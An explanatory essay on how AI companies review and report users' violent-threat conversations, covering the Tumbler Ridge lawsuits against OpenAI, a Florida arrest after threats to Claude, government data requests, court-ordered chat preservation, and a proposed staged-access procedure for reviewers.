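Accounts differ on why OpenAI didn't call the police in June 2025. CNA's *Family of Canada mass shooting victim sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has said nothing pointed to an imminent attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the staff who read the chats considered the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. It also alleges that OpenAI's leadership refused because the case fell short of a "higher threshold". Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, called the decision not to call the police an "egregious human error" by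 a company that had a reporting protocol.

The first two accounts can both be true, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. OpenAI's published threshold still requires a threat to be both, but its April 2026 statement describes the criteria as flexible, since a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) cites a letter in which OpenAI told federal ministers that it would now report the same user account. Two sets of rules with nearly the same wording thus led to opposite decisions, so users learn little from the published threshold unless OpenAI also explains how it applies it.

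After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered later and reported to the police. A company that bans a dangerous user without reporting her may lose track of her.

The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it walked away from mediation. Tom's Hardware counts 37 US lawsuits over the shooting besides the province's. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence and of "aiding and abetting" the shooting, and wants it to pay for a new school. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that Altman has apologised for not alerting the police and that Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient". The lawsuits haven't established that OpenAI is legally responsible. Bruno,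 who wants stricter rules, warns against assuming that a report would have prevented the attack.

Canada has not yet made such reports compulsory. Bill C-34 would require AI companies to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, and a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them. The bill does not set the national threshold for reporting threats to the police that British Columbia had asked for. Miller called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step". British Columbia also wants the Criminal Code changed to hold AI companies accountable, but the federal justice minister's office replied that existing law already applies to them, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). On 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected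 changes in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass the remaining stages in both houses, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

### The Florida arrest and other referrals

On 26 September 2026 a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office in Florida, according to the arrest report. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun in a message. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and Anthropic told the police. Officers detained her at home without incident. On 30 September she was charged with making a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, a felony.

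She told investigators she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The court scheduled her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for 2 November. The charge alone doesn't show whether the reviewer was right about her.

Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* explains that Florida's law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A defence lawyer could argue that a private chat becomes viewable only because the company reviews flagged chats, so the monitoring creates part of the offence. A prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's published policies tell users about such reviews.

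Tom's Hardware describes three other cases from 2026.

| Case | What the user wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, March, ChatGPT | He spoke of killing his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI. | He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. |
| San Antonio, August, an Anthropic chat | He asked about a shooting at a nearby primary school. The FBI alerted the police. | Police arrested him on a felony charge. |
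| San Francisco, August, Claude | The user threatened Anthropic's chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police. | No arrest or charge |

One guilty plea shows that some referrals are justified, but the four cases can't show how many are, because newspapers hear about arrests far more often than about mistaken police visits.

### Whether companies should report more

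The strongest reason to report more is that a mistaken report can bring police officers to an innocent person's door, while a missed one can leave eight people dead. British Columbia also rejects privacy as a defence, because OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email and internet addresses, and its privacy policy allowed it to inform the authorities to protect the public.

The base-rate arithmetic is a reason to limit how many conversations people read, but it doesn't refute this argument, because OpenAI's staff had already read the shooter's conversations by June 2025. Reporting her would not have exposed any other user. If the province's account is right, the only question left was whether to trust the reviewers' judgment.

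Bruno argues for outside scrutiny of the threshold, but thinks a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. In the invented example, it would send them about 10,000 harmless conversations a week. Companies that faced penalties only for failing to report would probably report anything doubtful.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai reports an angry reaction to OpenAI's announcement in August 2025 that it might contact the police. Some evidence of such chilling effects comes from Wikipedia, where Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US government. Reading an encyclopedia differs from confessing a violent thought, but people who use chatbots for support have told researchers that they disclose things they would hide from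 other people. If someone who fears his own anger says nothing, neither the chatbot nor anyone else can direct him to help.

Police involvement can also be dangerous for people in crisis, because armed officers at the door can make the situation worse. OpenAI's practice of sending suicidal users to helplines reflects this danger, but some users threaten themselves and others in the same conversation. The practice doesn't settle what reviewers should do when a threat against others seems to come mainly from despair.

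Psychotherapists have faced a similar question. In its 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask a question or arrange another appointment. A company reviewer has only text, often from someone in another country, and can't observe the writer to help judge whether the text is a diary entry or a plan.

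The best rule is probably a narrow legal duty to report when trained reviewers find a credible threat of serious violence, even if the user has set no date. The law would protect a company that decides reasonably and records its reasons, and would require companies to publish how many reports they make and what came of them. When the risk is credible but there is no plan, a crisis team, where one exists, may be a better first call than the police. The duty would not stop people from moving to models that run on their own computers, which no company monitors.

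### How safety records get other uses

Once a company keeps conversations for safety, other people can ask for them. European law's purpose limitation principle restricts what the company may do with the records, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering their disclosure. Companies also have people read conversations for reasons other than safety, as OpenAI does in Project Lily. Business Today describes contractors who reviewed Microsoft Copilot's image editor and could see users' prompts and uploaded photos. Some of the material was potentially illegal, but their job was to judge whether the edits were accurate, not to flag such material.

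Police requests are rising quickly. The table shows government requests to OpenAI, compiled from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and its *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payments | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

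In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same period. It provided data for both of its content requests, which covered eight accounts, and for seven of 20 requests for account details. Its report for the first half of 2025 lists none of these requests. These tables leave out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges.

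They also leave out the reports that companies make on their own initiative, such as the one in Florida. Without knowing how many such reports there were and how many turned out to be right, outsiders can't calculate the last row of the threat example for a real company.

Child protection accounts for far more reports. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matches with known images, which are seldom wrong. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images and is more likely to raise false alarms.

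When US authorities ask, OpenAI preserves an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. OpenAI (2026) also accepts subpoenas from private parties in civil cases and promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where legally possible.

The largest single case of preservation arose from the copyright lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles. On 13 May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many developers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or developers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the court upheld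 the order.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement to end the order. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after 26 September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Removing names doesn't make such chats anonymous. Customers with zero data retention were protected because OpenAI held no copy of their text, but the original order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete everyone else's chats.

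According to the attorney general, OpenAI gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs to the police but refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants the logs as evidence of what OpenAI knew. A company may have good reason to refuse a government that hasn't obtained a court order, but here it would also be withholding evidence against itself.

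Stored records can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held over a million log entries, including chat histories. Later that year the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age, so the records existed because of a safeguard.

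### Safeguards for opening a record

A company can limit what a reviewer sees and make each further step harder than the last. For a suspected threat, the procedure could work like this.

1. The reviewer sees the flagged message and a few lines around it, without a name. If it is clearly fiction, the reviewer closes the case.
2. If the message remains worrying, the reviewer gives a reason and opens the rest of that conversation.
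3. To open the user's other conversations, the reviewer needs the approval of a second person.
4. The name and address appear only when both agree to contact the police or someone else who can help.
5. The police receive the threat and the details they need to find the person, and must get a warrant for anything more.
6. Software records every view in a log that the reviewers can't change, and an auditor checks a sample.
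7. The company tells the user, after a delay if an immediate notice would endanger somebody.
8. A person who had no part in the decision hears any appeal.

In the invented example, about 209 conversations a week would reach the first step. If a reviewer clears 150 of them there, the reviewer reads only a few lines from the people in those conversations and learns none of their names. About 19 people would reach the fourth step.

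In an emergency, waiting for the second approver could be fatal. Hospitals solve a similar problem with emergency access, which lets a doctor open any patient's file at once but requires them to justify it afterwards. A reviewer who can't reach a colleague within minutes could do the same.

The table shows how far the two companies' published descriptions match this procedure.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
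|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure | A deeper investigation for a few cases, but the first reviewer can already consider the wider conversation | Review only through a controlled route, for example after a flag, by a small set of approved reviewers |
| Second approver | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Logged access | Limited access on secure systems, no log mentioned | A log reviewers can't alter, described for its most capable models |
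| Notice to the user | Before it answers a government request, with exceptions | When a government requests data, with exceptions |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's Access Transparency system sends business customers a record each time an employee views content it covers. The record arrives within two business days and gives the time, the reason, the department and the message's ID number, but not the employee's name. The system doesn't cover consumer accounts or the Enterprise version of the Claude app. If Anthropic preserves content for an investigation, it doesn't use the customer's own key to encrypt the copy, so the customer can no longer block access by withdrawing the key. The customer does receive a record of the preservation.

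If a reviewer opens a consumer's conversation and clears it, the consumer would normally never find out. Both companies' promises to notify users apply only to government requests, so a user whom a company reports on its own initiative may not learn of it until officers arrive. Notifying everyone a reviewer has cleared would let people complain about unjustified reading, but it could make users afraid to write honestly. A reasonable compromise might be to send each user a yearly summary of how many times a person opened their conversations and why.

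Appeals help only if the second review is independent of the first. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but a review should look for mistakes. An appeal against a ban also comes too late for someone the company has already reported to the police. Deleting the original conversation too early would make it harder to challenge either the ban or the police report, since the user couldn't prove, for example, that the flagged sentence was a quotation.

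### Who should read what in the hospital

The porter's threat is the case that a person most needs to read. He has named the colleague and the end of her Friday shift, so the danger is specific and close. The duty officer reads the message and the lines before it to check that the threat isn't a quotation or part of a story. He can then find out whether the colleague works on Friday or has complained about the porter before, which no AI company could do. If he still thinks the threat is real, he warns her and calls the police the same evening, and a second person reviews his decision the next morning.

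If the provider's staff also saw the message, they would know which hospital's account it came from but perhaps not the porter's name. The contract should therefore give them a telephone number that someone answers at night, because an email to the hospital's general address could go unread until after Friday.

In the case of the stolen login, the security team can reduce how much anyone has to read by asking the radiographer when she used the assistant. The two named people then open only the sessions she doesn't recognise, so they don't see her own questions. Asking her would alert her if she were the attacker, so the team should first copy the account's records to a place she can't reach.

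After the leak, somebody has to look at the uploaded spreadsheet to find out which patients to inform, but nobody needs to read the clerk's other conversations. Pharmacists can check the decline in the quality of dose advice by reading a small random sample of answers with the names removed. The sample shouldn't come from flagged conversations, because the classifier's mistakes would distort the result. If one answer in ten contains an error, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one error, so base rates cause far less trouble here than in a search for threats.
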